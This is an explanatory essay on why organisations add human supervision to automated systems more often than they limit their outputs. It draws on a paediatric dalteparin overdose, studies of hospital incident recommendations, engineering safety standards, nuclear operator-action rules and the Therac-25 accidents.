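# Why organisations add human supervision instead of limiting what automated systems may do

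## Supervising an automated system or limiting what it may do

Hospitals, airlines, carmakers, banks and public agencies use automated systems to make or recommend decisions that people used to make alone. Some of these decisions can cause death, injury, loss of liberty or serious financial loss. When a system produces a dangerous decision, the organisation can assign a person to check the system's outputs or restrict what it may output. Many organisations choose the checker, although safety engineers have ranked restrictions above human checks for decades.

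A hospital accident shows what each choice involves. In March 2020 doctors at an English hospital decided to treat a blood clot in a four-year-old girl's leg with dalteparin, a blood-thinning drug. She weighed 15.2 kg and the recommended dose was 100 units per kilogram twice a day, so a junior doctor calculated a dose of 1,520 units and rounded it down to 1,500. He then used the hospital's electronic prescribing software to pick a pre-filled syringe from a list set up for adults. The software filled in the dose that went with the syringe, 15,000 units, which he meant to change but did not. The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB) found that the girl received ten times the intended dose on five occasions over one weekend. A scan afterwards showed a new bleed in her brain.

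To prevent a repeat, the hospital could require a nurse to confirm each dose, but on this ward a second nurse already checked medicines before a colleague gave them. A pharmacist who checked this prescription thought the dose was high, looked it up, saw the "15" and passed it. Several nurses questioned the dose, and one called it "whacking". But the doctor had written in a comment box that the prescription followed a discussion with haematology, and the nurses took that as the explanation. HSIB counted seven successive checks before anyone found the error. The nurse who found it was preparing another child's medicine when she noticed a box with an unfamiliar purple band. Hours later, after the girl had vomited blood, the nurse went back and worked out the dose.

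The hospital could instead set a maximum dose that the software cannot exceed. HSIB found no such limit in the system. The nurse who caught the error told investigators that she rarely gave more than 5,000 units, and a flat limit at that figure would have blocked the 15,000. It would also have blocked the correct dose for any patient over 50 kg and allowed a threefold overdose of 4,500 units for this girl. A limit per kilogram is more precise; an illustrative limit of 200 units per kilogram would have capped her dose at 3,040 units. But this works only if someone has entered the child's weight, and in this case nobody had. The pharmacy team had tried to build a fixed dalteparin protocol for children but could not sign it off, because the software could not handle a child's dose that fell between two steps.

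### What counts as supervision

Human supervision means that an organisation assigns a person to watch, approve or correct what an automated system does. Laws and regulators usually call it human oversight. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), defines it as at least one person monitoring the system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add that supervision has to be deliberate, meaning that the organisation must give somebody the job and train them for it. By that standard, the nurse who spotted the purple band was not supervising the prescription, because that job belonged to other people, who had approved it.

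An output limit is a restriction built into a system or its permitted use that prevents certain outputs or actions whatever the supervisor does. Supervision, by contrast, fails when the supervisor makes the wrong decision. If a nurse wrongly confirms a dose of 15,000 units, the child gets 15,000 units, unless the software caps the dose at 5,000.

In the arrangement known as human in the loop, a person must approve each output before it takes effect. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares this person to a gate, since nothing goes through without them. A person who monitors the system and can step in is more like a switch, because the system carries on unless they act. If a nurse supervising a system that gives medication is called away to an emergency, the patient's dose is delayed until she returns if she has to approve it, but is given on time if she is only monitoring.

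A pharmacist who reviews last week's prescriptions cannot undo the doses already given, but can protect later patients by changing the software's settings or retraining staff. Baum and Laux classify supervision by whether the person can act before the output takes effect, however long that takes. If a hospital holds each day's prescriptions until a pharmacist has checked them, the pharmacist can still stop a bad one, so they do not count this as review after the fact. The EDPS also concentrates on supervision during operation because a person can then act before the output takes effect.

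Each position has drawbacks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human approval of every output as the strongest but slowest control, which turns into rubber-stamping when volume is high. A person who reviews overall performance can cover far more decisions but learns of harm to an individual late. A hospital can use several positions at once. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient, a system designer watches for declining accuracy across many patients, and a compliance officer orders retraining based on patients' reports.

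### What a limit can restrict

The dose ceiling restricts the size of an output. Banks could do the same with a maximum payment, or carmakers with a maximum speed.

A limit can also rule out a type of output, whatever its size. ECRI's *Implement High-Leverage and Layered Risk-Reduction Strategies Using ISMP's Hierarchy of Effectiveness*, a 2026 guide to medication safety, gives the example of vincristine, a cancer drug that doctors give into a vein and can kill if it enters the spinal fluid. A hospital can build its record system so that nobody can change the intravenous route on a vincristine order. The ward in the dalteparin case had a similar limit for some other drugs. It kept paper charts for medicines with variable doses because the software could not manage them safely.

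Other limits restrict the conditions under which a system may run. The hospital could have confined the software to adult wards, where it had run for eight years, or locked the dose field until someone entered the patient's weight. The EDPS wants safeguards of this kind in addition to human operators, because knowing a system's limitations is not enough if the system can still run outside them.

A system that is fully withdrawn produces no outputs. The hospital later removed its children's services from the software's rollout while it waited for a different system, though HSIB notes that the overdose did not directly cause that decision.

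Baum and Laux treat some limits as a form of human control, which they call anticipatory, because a person sets the range of permitted decisions beforehand and adjusts it after seeing how the system behaves. Their point is fair, and it means that a well-maintained limit could in principle partly satisfy a law requiring "human oversight". In practice, though, supervision may fail on a Sunday night with two tired nurses on shift, when a ceiling would still hold.

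### The hierarchy of controls

Workplace safety has a standard ranking for choices like these, called the hierarchy of controls. The version in *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), has five levels, with the most effective at the top. The CDC wrote it for hazards such as chemicals and machinery, but most of it also applies to the prescribing software.

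1. Elimination removes the hazard at its source, for example by changing a process so that it no longer uses a toxic chemical. The hospital would stop the software from filling in doses for children.
2. Substitution replaces the source of the hazard with something safer, such as plant-based ink for solvent-based ink. The hospital would install software designed for children, after comparing the new risks with the old ones.
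3. Engineering controls keep the hazard from reaching the worker, through barriers, ventilation or modified equipment. The dose ceiling belongs here. According to CDC, the best of these controls are part of the original design, need little action from users and prevent users from tampering with them.
4. Administrative controls change how people work, through training, job rotation, rest breaks or restricted access. A rule that a nurse must confirm each dose is an administrative control.
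5. Personal protective equipment means gloves, hard hats and respirators, which work only when people wear them correctly and consistently. Dose checking has no close equivalent.

CDC ranks the first three levels highest because they work without much human involvement, whereas the last two need "significant and ongoing effort by workers and their supervisors". Differences in cost and timing may help explain why organisations so often start from the bottom. According to CDC, elimination and substitution may be the simplest and cheapest options while a process is still being designed, but they can be the hardest to fit into an existing one. Engineering controls can cost more at first, though they tend to cost less to run. If an organisation discovers a dangerous fault after installation, the better options are at their most expensive, but it can introduce a new rule for staff the same day.

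In 2001 the US Department of Veterans Affairs adapted the ranking for hospitals. Its Action Hierarchy appears in IHI's *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm*, a guide to investigating medical accidents from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement. It has three groups, sorted mainly by how far a measure relies on people remembering to do something correctly:

| Group | Examples |
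|---|---|
| Stronger actions | Tubing that connects only the correct way; simpler processes; one standard model of medication pump |
| Intermediate actions | Two nurses calculating a high-risk dose independently; checklists; computer alerts for drug interactions; extra staff at busy times |
| Weaker actions | One person reviewing another's calculation; alarms and caution labels; new policies; training |

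Double checks, warnings and training, the usual parts of human supervision, are all in the weaker group. The guide calls for at least one stronger or intermediate action from each investigation, and allows weaker ones as a stopgap until something better is in place. *Development of Strong Corrective Actions* (2016), from the Joint Commission, which accredits many American hospitals, is stricter and calls for at least one stronger or intermediate action for every root cause.

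The nurse's confirmation could fall under either of the two entries for dose calculation. If she works out the dose herself from the child's weight and the reference book, her check is independent and the measure is intermediate. If she reads the number on the screen and agrees with it, the measure is weaker. HSIB concluded that the checks in the dalteparin case were not independent, because staff made them against the same prescribing record and had seen the same reassuring comment. A policy that only requires a second nurse to confirm the dose allows either kind of check.

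### Combinations and hard cases

A hospital can combine limits with supervision. It could set the software to block any dose above 200 units per kilogram, require an independent calculation for doses between 120 and 200, and leave ordinary doses to the routine check. (These figures are again illustrative and have no clinical basis.) The limit would stop doses that no child should receive, and nurses would focus on unusual doses that might be right. Such doses were common enough on the dalteparin ward that nurses had grown used to prescriptions outside the reference range.

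ECRI recommends layers of this kind, arguing that a single measure is rarely enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes a similar division: people approve each case that exceeds a set value or involves vulnerable people, and monitor the rest. A checklist on human intervention from the EDPS (2026) likewise asks for more formal and fail-safe supervision where the risk to people is high. The EDPS's 2025 paper adds that supervision should complement a sound system, not make up for a defective one.

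Some measures are hard to place in either category. Medication safety specialists distinguish a hard stop, which blocks an action, from a soft stop, which warns the user but lets them continue. These terms are not always used strictly. Pharmacy Times (2007) applies "hard stop" to a computer system that lets staff override certain warnings after typing a note, such as the reason for the drug. Sources also classify warnings differently. ECRI gives soft stops a middle rank, while *Pharmaceutical Interventions for Inpatients with Liver Cirrhosis and Liver Transplantation*, a review of experimental studies, counts software that warns of an overdose as an engineering control, on the same level as a physical barrier.

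A pharmacist's mandatory release is the hardest case to classify as either supervision or a limit. Pharmacy Times describes a till that will not ring up a prescription until a pharmacist has recorded a final verification. Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, found that the safety measures planned by clinical teams in four British hospitals included prescribing software that held back each prescription until a pharmacist had checked it. They classed this as an engineering control. They classed a ward pharmacist checking patients' medicine lists and talking staff through their errors as an administrative control, and therefore weak, although pharmacists were making much the same judgements in both cases. The software does prevent staff from skipping the check on a busy day. But an overdose still goes out if the pharmacist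 passes it, as one did in 2020, so mandatory release is better understood as human supervision that software enforces.

### Three views

Many safety engineers think an organisation should limit the system first and leave people to handle the remaining risk, because a limit does not depend on anyone paying attention. Others think human judgement often does better than a fixed limit. Liberati and colleagues lend this view support by arguing that a measure succeeds when it fits the hazard and the setting, whatever its rank among safety measures. A more suspicious view is that supervision mainly protects the organisation by giving it someone to blame. The EDPS warns against using a human to deflect accountability, and Gaube and colleagues warn against giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm.

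Much of this disagreement depends on facts. The argument for limiting the software is much weaker if supervisors reliably catch errors. It is also weaker if limits have serious drawbacks, such as blocking or delaying many correct doses. It also matters who bears the harm when a check fails, since a hospital that can blame a nurse has less reason to pay for better software. And the law may favour one response over the other, for instance by applying lighter rules to a decision once a person has taken part in it.

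## How often organisations choose supervision

The best records of this choice come from hospitals, because many of them have to investigate serious accidents and write down what they will change. They most often respond to an accident by training or reminding the staff they already have, and seldom by setting a limit or assigning an extra person to check.

### What hospitals change after an accident

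In *Our first review*, Kwok, Mah and Pang (2020) read all 214 investigations of serious incidents in Hong Kong's 43 public hospitals and institutes between October 2016 and September 2018. Nearly two-thirds of the incidents were medication errors that could have caused death or permanent harm. The investigations produced 760 recommendations. Two of the researchers independently rated each one on a local version of the Veterans Affairs ranking, and the third decided where they could not agree. They rated 18 recommendations (2%) as strong, 116 (15%) as medium and 626 (82%) as weak.

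Of the weak recommendations, 466 were for training, education or counselling, and 104 were for further study. The rest were for new procedures or policies (29), warnings and labels (20) and double checks (7). Counting further study as weak may make the results look worse than they were, because a recommendation to look into a software change counts as weak even if the hospital later makes the change. Kwok and colleagues expected some of these studies to lead to stronger action.

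Only 13 of the 760 recommendations clearly added supervision: the seven double checks, and six calls for closer supervision that the researchers rated as medium. Including 25 audits brings the total to 38, or 5%. Limits were even rarer, with two recommendations for engineering controls such as interlocks, which prevent a wrong step, and 15 for software changes, some of which may have been limits. The 82% is therefore not the share of cases in which a hospital preferred supervision to a limit.

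Some of the training, though, aimed to strengthen an existing human check. In one group of incidents, patients received drugs they were known to be allergic to. Staff had typed the allergy into a free-text box, so the software could not compare it with the prescription and alert anyone. Some investigations recommended training, or telling staff to check allergy histories properly. Others recommended converting the free text into entries the software could read, which would have added a warning but not a limit. The hospitals that chose training kept the human check as their main safeguard without assigning anyone new to it.

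Valkonen, Haatainen and colleagues (2024), in *Improvement proposals and actions in medication error reports*, classified 5,463 reports from Kuopio University Hospital in Finland by the strongest action each one documented. In 63 reports that action was a double check. Only one report documented a forcing function, a design that stops the user from continuing until some condition is met, and none documented a barrier. These counts suggest a preference for checks over limits, but an uncertain one, because a further 63 reports documented automation or computerisation, which may have included some limits. Discussion or counselling was far more common, at 1,486 reports.

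The pattern also appears when measures are not rated as weak or strong. In *Experience feedback committees*, François, Lecoanet and colleagues (2018) sorted 206 corrective actions at Grenoble University Hospital in France by type alone. Changes to how a department organised its work made up 34%, new or revised procedures 30% and staff training 22%. Only 8% were improvements to a device.

### Why hospitals choose weaker actions

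Training is easier to complete than a redesign. *Putting the ‘Action’ in RCA2* (2024) covers 148 corrective actions that an American teaching hospital chose after 67 safety events in 2020 and 2021. The researchers rated 56.8% of the actions as weak, 24.3% as intermediate and 10.1% as strong, and lacked the information to rate the rest. By the end of 2023 the hospital had completed 97.6% of the weak actions, 80.6% of the intermediate ones and 73.3% of the strong ones. However, there were only 15 strong actions, so their lower completion rate reflects just four unfinished projects.

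Kwok and colleagues describe obstacles that would stall strong actions, although the completion rates do not show whether these obstacles were the cause. All of Hong Kong's public hospitals share one electronic system for patient records. If an investigation panel finds a fault in it, the proposed fix has to go through consultation at several levels, approval by various committees and a series of feasibility tests, which usually takes months if not years. Colleagues may also doubt that the panel found the real cause, or resent a change to everyone's work over what they see as one person's mistake. A panel can avoid these obstacles by recommending a training session in its own department.

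*Mind the gap between recommendation and implementation*, an earlier study of what happens after investigations, shows the appeal of a local fix. Hospitals had acted on fewer than half of the completed investigations, and most of the changes they made were small. One interviewee had written a new document and added an item to the checklist surgeons use before operating. The interviewee didn't need to involve anyone outside the department and called the problem "very easy and straightforward" to solve.

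Staff who report errors sometimes propose stronger actions than the organisation takes. In 253 of the Kuopio reports, staff proposed a strong action, such as a change to the software. Only 25 of those reports ended with a strong action, while 98 ended with a weak one and 95 with no action or a vague entry. Managers may have done somewhat more than these figures show, because the hospital did not require them to document their actions.

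The way investigators explain an accident also affects what they recommend. In Hong Kong, they attributed 152 of 504 root causes to staff violating a policy or guideline. Many of these reports described someone who had forgotten a step or was unaware of the situation, although a violation is supposed to be deliberate. When a panel blamed staff behaviour, it generally recommended retraining the people involved or sharing the incident at a meeting. The investigations produced 134 stronger or intermediate recommendations, about one for every four root causes, while the Joint Commission standard is one for every root cause.

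Kwok and colleagues attribute much of this to a lack of expertise. Hong Kong's Hospital Authority had last run central training for investigators in 2009, and many panel members knew little about designing safer systems. But expertise does not seem to be enough. HSIB, which investigated the dalteparin overdose, was a national body whose investigators worked with ideas such as the hierarchy of controls. In *From safety science to operational reality*, Peerally, Sutton and colleagues (2026) rated 39 recommendations from HSIB's 2021 and 2022 reports, judging 36 weak, three intermediate and none strong.

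In focus groups, investigators at HSIB's successor said they had softened recommendations because the organisations receiving them called the originals unachievable. One said a lack of money or political will sometimes prevented the right measure. A senior representative of one recipient organisation said the investigators had not made a business case, measured the scale of the problem or assessed the cost of solving it. HSIB also addressed almost all its recommendations to national bodies, which are better placed to write policies than to change equipment on a ward. It may have expected hospitals to turn some of its weak recommendations into stronger local measures, though Peerally and colleagues doubt that this happens easily.

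### Whether newer investigations changed the pattern

Many health services have tried to improve their recommendations by changing how they investigate accidents. The older method, root cause analysis, is meant to trace an accident to its underlying causes, but in practice it often stops at a member of staff. Systems-based investigation gives more attention to how equipment, workload and organisation combine to produce an accident.

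One English mental health trust changed how it investigated incidents in 2023. In *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*, Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) compared seven of its reports from before the change with seven from after. The newer reports involved patients and families more and paid more attention to the system, but their recommendations were no stronger. Administrative controls rose from 82% of recommendations to 89% and design controls fell from 14% to 10%, so there is no sign of a move towards limits. Checks on whether staff were complying with a task or policy rose from 4% to 11%, but the type of case may explain this increase, because the newer reports all concerned non-accidental deaths or homicides while the older ones covered a wider range of incidents.

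*Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues, 2025) analysed 300 Australian hospital investigations of very serious incidents from 2022 and 2023. In almost all of them, the investigators claimed to take a systems approach. Bowditch and colleagues rated 6% of the recommendations as strong, 51% as medium and 43% as weak. However, 250 of the medium ratings went to reviews or improvements of existing policies. Valkonen and colleagues put rules and policies in the weak group, which would raise the Australian weak share to about 62%.

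Some strong actions also add human supervision rather than a limit. Bowditch and colleagues give the example of changing an electronic record so that only a doctor of registrar grade or above can authorise changes to a patient's criteria for an emergency call. Software enforces the supervision here, as it does with the pharmacist's mandatory release.

An exception is Shaqra General Hospital in Saudi Arabia, where leaders toured the wards and discussed problems with staff. *Changes in Patient Safety Culture Alongside Leadership WalkRounds in Shaqra General Hospital* rates 12 of 51 follow-up actions as strong and only seven as weak. The researchers selected these 51 from 163 candidates, and a third of them concerned staffing and scheduling, so they are hard to compare with responses to accidents. Having people with authority over budgets and rotas take part may also have helped.

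| Study | What the researchers rated | Strong | Medium | Weak | Unclear or no action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwok and colleagues | 760 recommendations | 2% | 15% | 82% | – |
| *Putting the ‘Action’ in RCA2* | 148 corrective actions | 10% | 24% | 57% | 9% |
| Valkonen and colleagues | Documented actions in 5,463 reports | 2% | 9% | 47% | 42% |
| Bowditch and colleagues | 1,006 recommendations, some with several ratings | 6% | 51% | 43% | 1% |
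| Peerally and colleagues | 39 national recommendations | 0% | 8% | 92% | – |
| *Changes in Patient Safety Culture Alongside Leadership WalkRounds in Shaqra General Hospital* | 51 selected actions | 24% | 63% | 14% | – |

### How far the counts apply to automated systems

Most of these incidents did not involve an automated decision. Falls made up 15% of the Australian incidents, and in 29 of the Hong Kong cases staff had left an instrument or other material inside a patient. A hospital has no automated output to limit in cases like these. But it can set a maximum dose in prescribing software, so organisations that run automated systems may choose limits more often than the hospital figures suggest. They may choose limits less often, however, if an outside supplier controls the software.

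The counts also miss limits that already work. If prescribing software blocks a tenfold overdose, there is no accident to investigate. The counts would also miss a system that an organisation withdrew without a formal investigation.

The ratings also cannot show that limits prevent more harm than checks, because the researchers rated each measure by its type and assumed that the types at the top of the hierarchy work best. Kwok and colleagues did not examine whether the recommendations reduced accidents, so their figures are proof that hospitals choose ineffective measures only if one already accepts the hierarchy.

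The rankings disagree about more than warnings. Valkonen and colleagues compared three of them before building their own. IHI's puts simplifying a process in its strongest group, while the other two put it in the middle. Challinor and colleagues say these rankings suit stable hazards and standard processes better than mental healthcare, where risks emerge unpredictably and staff have to use judgement. A ward can fit an alarm to the top of a door that a patient might use for self-harm, but many of the ward's other risks have no similar fix.

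### What firms do with AI

For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, in fields including telecoms, defence, cars, banking and government. All of them were using generative AI to develop software or building it into products. Almost all agreed that having a human in the loop is the current default. One retail bank's policy requires a human in the loop for every AI system.

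Many interviewees expected to relax this arrangement as trust grew, with a person monitoring the system and stepping in only occasionally. A consultant who worked on underwater vehicles for energy companies wanted people in the loop at the start. He said firms could "incrementally release the human" once they had confidence in the system. At a defence company, national law was an obstacle to this change because it requires a human to be responsible for lethal decisions.

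The same firms that made human review the default also limited what their AI could do. Several in safety-critical fields confined the AI to completing code inside components that people had designed. The bank that requires human review also restricts its customer assistant to answers based on retrieved documents. A national digital service masks citizens' personal data before it reaches the model. The service adopted this limit while it was still writing its AI policies, when about 94% of its development staff were using AI tools every day.

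At the software companies in the study, the amount of AI output to check was growing faster than people's capacity to check it. Firms may therefore cut back on review because they lack time, whether or not the system has proved reliable. Limits on what the system may do matter more when people review less of its work. The underwater-vehicle consultant recalled engineers who gave a vehicle more autonomy without first repeating the controlled tests. During a trial, the $5 million vehicle went off course after the third obstacle, which triggered its kill switch.

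Bosch and colleagues chose their interviewees for variety, so the answers do not show how common each arrangement is among firms in general. The answers also mostly cover how firms set up their AI rather than what the firms did after it produced something dangerous.

None of these studies directly measures the choice between supervision and limits. To do that, researchers would need to collect dangerous outputs from automated systems and record which responses each organisation considered, what they would have cost and which one it chose. The Hong Kong allergy cases come closest, because several investigations of the same software fault chose different remedies. But Kwok and colleagues do not report how many chose training and how many a software change.

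## The engineering case for limits first

Engineers who design weapons, machinery and medical devices work to standards that rank training last among ways to reduce risk. A hospital panel has more freedom and can recommend training even after tracing an accident to dangerous software. The engineering standards are based on the view that even well-trained people will sometimes miss a warning or skip a step, so a design that depends on them will eventually hurt someone.

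### What the standards require

The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* sets out how contractors should make military systems safe, including their software. The 2012 text lists five kinds of safety measure "in order of decreasing effectiveness":

1. Choose a design or material that removes the hazard altogether.
2. Change the design so that an accident is less likely or less severe.
3. Add engineered features or devices, such as ones that interrupt an accident as it develops.
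4. Add warning devices that alert people to the danger.
5. Provide signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

Designers should move down the list only when the options above are not feasible or leave too much risk. If a hazard could kill or permanently disable someone, or cause a loss of at least $1 million, they should avoid relying on the fifth group alone. A rule that someone must approve each output of an automated system is a procedure, so on its own it would not be enough for such a hazard. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882C* already put procedures and training last in 1993.

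However, "should be avoided" is not a ban, and designers only have to reduce risk "within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance". A project that is late and over budget could reject a redesign as infeasible and use a training course instead. The contractor would still have to record each hazard, the measures it identified, the expected effect of each alternative and the measures it chose. Hospital studies of the same choice lack this information.

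Under the same standard, training and warnings can never eliminate a hazard. Designers rate the probability of each accident from "frequent" to "improbable", with a separate level, "eliminated", for hazards that no longer exist. A hospital might train its doctors until a tenfold overdose was improbable, but it could call the hazard eliminated only after changing the software.

The standard does give makers some credit for human involvement. If software acts autonomously and a fault could kill someone, the maker has to analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety. The maker can skip the code analysis if an operator or other controller has to complete each command and independent backups cover each known hazard. Because adding a person can save some work, makers have a reason to do it even if that person catches few errors.

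ISO 12100, the international machinery standard, is firmer about instructions. Standards Malaysia's *Safety of machinery* (2012), a national edition with identical content, sets out three steps. The designer first makes the machine itself safer, for instance by limiting the speed of its moving parts. The designer then adds guards and protective devices, including devices that stop a machine from exceeding a set pressure or load. Warnings, operating procedures and advice on training come last and "shall not be a substitute" for the first two steps. The steps follow this order because built-in measures are likely to keep working, whereas guards can fail or be bypassed and users may not follow instructions.

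Designers also have to plan for how people behave at work. ISO 12100's examples of foreseeable behaviour include lapses in concentration, taking the "line of least resistance" and giving in to pressure to keep the machine running. A designer who expects operators to rush a check on a busy day has to treat this as a hazard. A revision of the standard was still a draft in the summer of 2026, when DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026) was open for public comment.

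ISO 14971, the risk standard for medical devices, follows a similar order. BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971* describes the preferred option as a design in which the hazardous situation cannot occur, such as electrical equipment whose high-voltage parts nobody can touch. If that is impossible, the maker adds protective measures to the device or its manufacturing process. Marcelo Trevino, writing for auditors, explains that makers provide instructions and warnings when protective measures do not reduce the risk enough. The 2019 edition added user training to this last option, according to Medical Device HQ's *What is new in ISO 14971:2019*. A maker of prescribing software following this order would consider removing adult syringes from the list for children, then setting a dose ceiling, before telling doctors to check the dose.

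These standards are for designers, which may help explain why organisations that buy automated systems so often respond to danger with supervision. ISO 12100 lists supervision, safe working procedures, training and extra safeguards among the measures open to a machine's user, but it treats these measures as outside its scope and does not rank them. A hospital that wants a dose ceiling may have to ask its supplier for one. If the supplier refuses, the hospital is left mostly with the measures that engineers trust least.

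### Inherently safer design

Trevor Kletz, a chemical engineer and safety adviser at the British company ICI, argued that designers should try to remove a hazard before they try to control it. In 1974 an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people after a large quantity of hot cyclohexane escaped. Kletz asked why plants held so much of such chemicals, and his 1978 article "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak" argued for holding less. Another response to the explosion was to look for better ways of keeping the chemicals inside the pipes.

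Kletz's approach became known as inherently safer design. An engineer can use less of a dangerous substance, replace it with a safer one, or use it at a lower temperature or pressure. Simplifying the plant also gives people fewer opportunities to make a mistake. A standard example is the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, where methyl isocyanate escaped from a pesticide plant and killed thousands of people. The chemical was an intermediate, made on the way to the final product, and Kletz pointed out that storing it was convenient but not essential. If the plant had used the chemical as fast as it made it, there would have been little to leak, whatever the operators did that night.

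This goes further than adding an alarm or an automatic shut-off, because those can break and need maintenance. In the dalteparin case, a ceiling based on the child's weight is an added safeguard, whereas removing adult syringes from the list on a children's ward is inherently safer, since a doctor could no longer pick the 15,000-unit dose by mistake. But removing them could also stop the ward from prescribing properly for a heavy teenager. ISO 12100 requires designers to check whether each new measure, including an inherently safer design, creates hazards of its own.

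### Thirty minutes without the operator

Nuclear regulators set a minimum time that a plant should stay safe without help from its operators, which in Britain is about 30 minutes. According to *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the period starts when the plant alerts operators that a safety system needs to act. Automatic systems should then be able to keep the plant safe on their own for the full half-hour, so they need, for example, enough cooling water to last that long.

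Similar rules exist outside Britain. ONR quotes one from the association of western European nuclear regulators, which measures the time from the event that causes the fault, not from the alert. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency suggests at least 30 minutes for actions in the control room and at least 60 minutes for those elsewhere on the site.

Engineers describe this as giving no credit to operator action. During the half-hour, operators may still start a safety system early or try to restore one that has failed, but the owner cannot count on these actions when showing that the plant is safe. Operators should not be able to switch off a system that is responding correctly, so the rule also limits the human supervisors.

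In an invented example, operators need 12 minutes to understand a fault and 8 minutes to start a pump. They could finish in 20 minutes, but the safety analysis cannot assume that they begin work on the pump before minute 30, so in the analysis they finish at minute 38. If the reactor needs the pump by minute 35, the design fails the test, even though the operators would probably have started the pump in time. The designer could then automate the pump or provide more cooling water. If the operators needed 40 minutes to understand the fault, the analysis would assume that they begin at minute 40 and finish at minute 48.

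According to ONR, operators are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they are under stress and facing many alarms without a full picture of the situation. ONR acknowledges that nobody derived the 30-minute figure from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. The figure is meant to make designers provide automatic systems big enough to cope. It is therefore a cautious convention rather than a measurement of human ability.

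The rule covers only the accidents that a plant's designers planned for, and ONR assesses responses to more severe accidents using best estimates. Owners of older plants can argue for earlier human action, but they have to explain why automation is not reasonably practicable and show that the alarm is obvious, the action is simple and operators train for it regularly. ONR gives the example of a crane driver, who might reasonably get credit for reacting in less than 30 minutes because the driver is already in control of the crane, can easily recognise the few possible faults, and always responds by stopping.

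The crane driver's conditions are a useful test for human supervision elsewhere. Few of them held for the pharmacist who checked the dalteparin prescription, who had no clear signal that the dose was wrong and had to decide whether an unusual dose might be right.

The nuclear rule also shows that regulators can put limits first and still trust automation. They want automatic protection because they expect it to be more reliable than a person in the first minutes of an accident. They also want it to have one well-defined job and to work independently of the operators' judgement.

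### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, made the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that could treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987 the machine gave massive overdoses to six people, some of whom died. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the events from lawsuits, correspondence and government records.

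An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that stopped the beam from running in a dangerous configuration. For the Therac-25, AECL relied more on software for this protection and chose not to duplicate all the hardware safeguards. Leveson and Turner saw other companies making the same choice, either because they thought interlocks were not worth the expense or because they trusted software more.

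AECL had little basis for its trust. Its 1983 safety analysis assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and did not count any that remained. The analysis put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

The Therac-20 turned out to have related software errors, but nobody had noticed them because its hardware interlocks prevented any injuries. Similar faults hurt people on the Therac-25, which lacked those interlocks. This is unusually direct evidence for limits, although the comparison is imperfect because the machines differed in other ways. The case also suggests a drawback of limits, because the interlocks hid the errors. AECL might have found them earlier if someone had investigated why the interlocks were tripping.

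With fewer interlocks, the Therac-25 depended more on its operators, who had little chance of catching an overdose. BTW Media, a technology news site, reports that the machine showed dangerous conditions as mere treatment pauses, with cryptic messages. Harmless pauses were frequent, so operators had learned to resume treatment. The dose display didn't help either, because an intense beam overwhelmed the sensors and made them indicate a low dose. Leveson and Turner conclude that a manufacturer cannot leave operators to verify a machine without giving them "some means of detecting errors".

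In practice the patients detected the overdoses. The first, a woman in Marietta, Georgia, felt a "red-hot" sensation and told the technician that the machine had burned her. The technician replied that this was impossible. When the hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the beam could have failed to spread out properly, its engineers answered three days later that it could not have.

AECL then spent almost two years on corrective actions. It blamed a small switch for an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, although its engineers could not reproduce the failure. It modified the switch and claimed that this made the machine 100,000 times safer. In September a consultant for the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent sensor to check the position of the turntable, which moves the right equipment into the beam for each type of treatment. In November a Canadian regulator asked AECL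 for more hardware interlocks.

AECL did not fit the sensor at that stage, and four of the six overdoses came after the consultant's recommendation. They happened at Yakima, Washington, in December 1985 and January 1987, and at Tyler, Texas, in March and April 1986. After the first incident at each hospital, AECL told the hospital that an overdose was impossible, and it suggested that Tyler might have an electrical problem. It is hard to know whether the sensor alone would have prevented all four overdoses, because the Tyler and second Yakima accidents involved different software errors.

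After the second Tyler overdose, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared the machine defective and asked for a corrective action plan. Hospitals kept using the machine under interim operating instructions while AECL and the FDA argued over successive versions of the plan. Four days after the second Yakima overdose, AECL sent users a bulletin warning that the machine could start the radiation if they edited a prescription with the normal editing keys after typing the beam command. Operators had to remember the bulletin, because nothing else protected against this.

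In February 1987 the FDA decided that software alone could not make the machine safe. One of its directors wrote in an internal memo that it was "impossible" for the agency to find all the ways the software might fail. The FDA told AECL that a hardware interlock on the turntable appeared to be necessary, and asked it to advise hospitals to stop routine treatment until AECL had carried out an approved plan. At a meeting the next month, users complained that nobody independent had evaluated the software, and AECL's representative replied that such an evaluation "might not be possible".

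AECL issued the fifth and final revision of its plan in July 1987. By then it had agreed to changes including the turntable interlock and a hardware circuit that shuts off the beam after a single pulse if the radiation is at an unsafe level. As late as June, a new safety analysis had found four potentially hazardous subsystems that the previous version of the plan did not cover.

The shut-off circuit shows why engineers value limits. A programmer has to find a software error before fixing it, and an operator has to notice that something is wrong and interpret it correctly, but the circuit only has to measure the radiation, whatever caused it. An FDA official later wrote that the agency could not be certain it had found every software problem, but was confident the new safety features would prevent catastrophic results.

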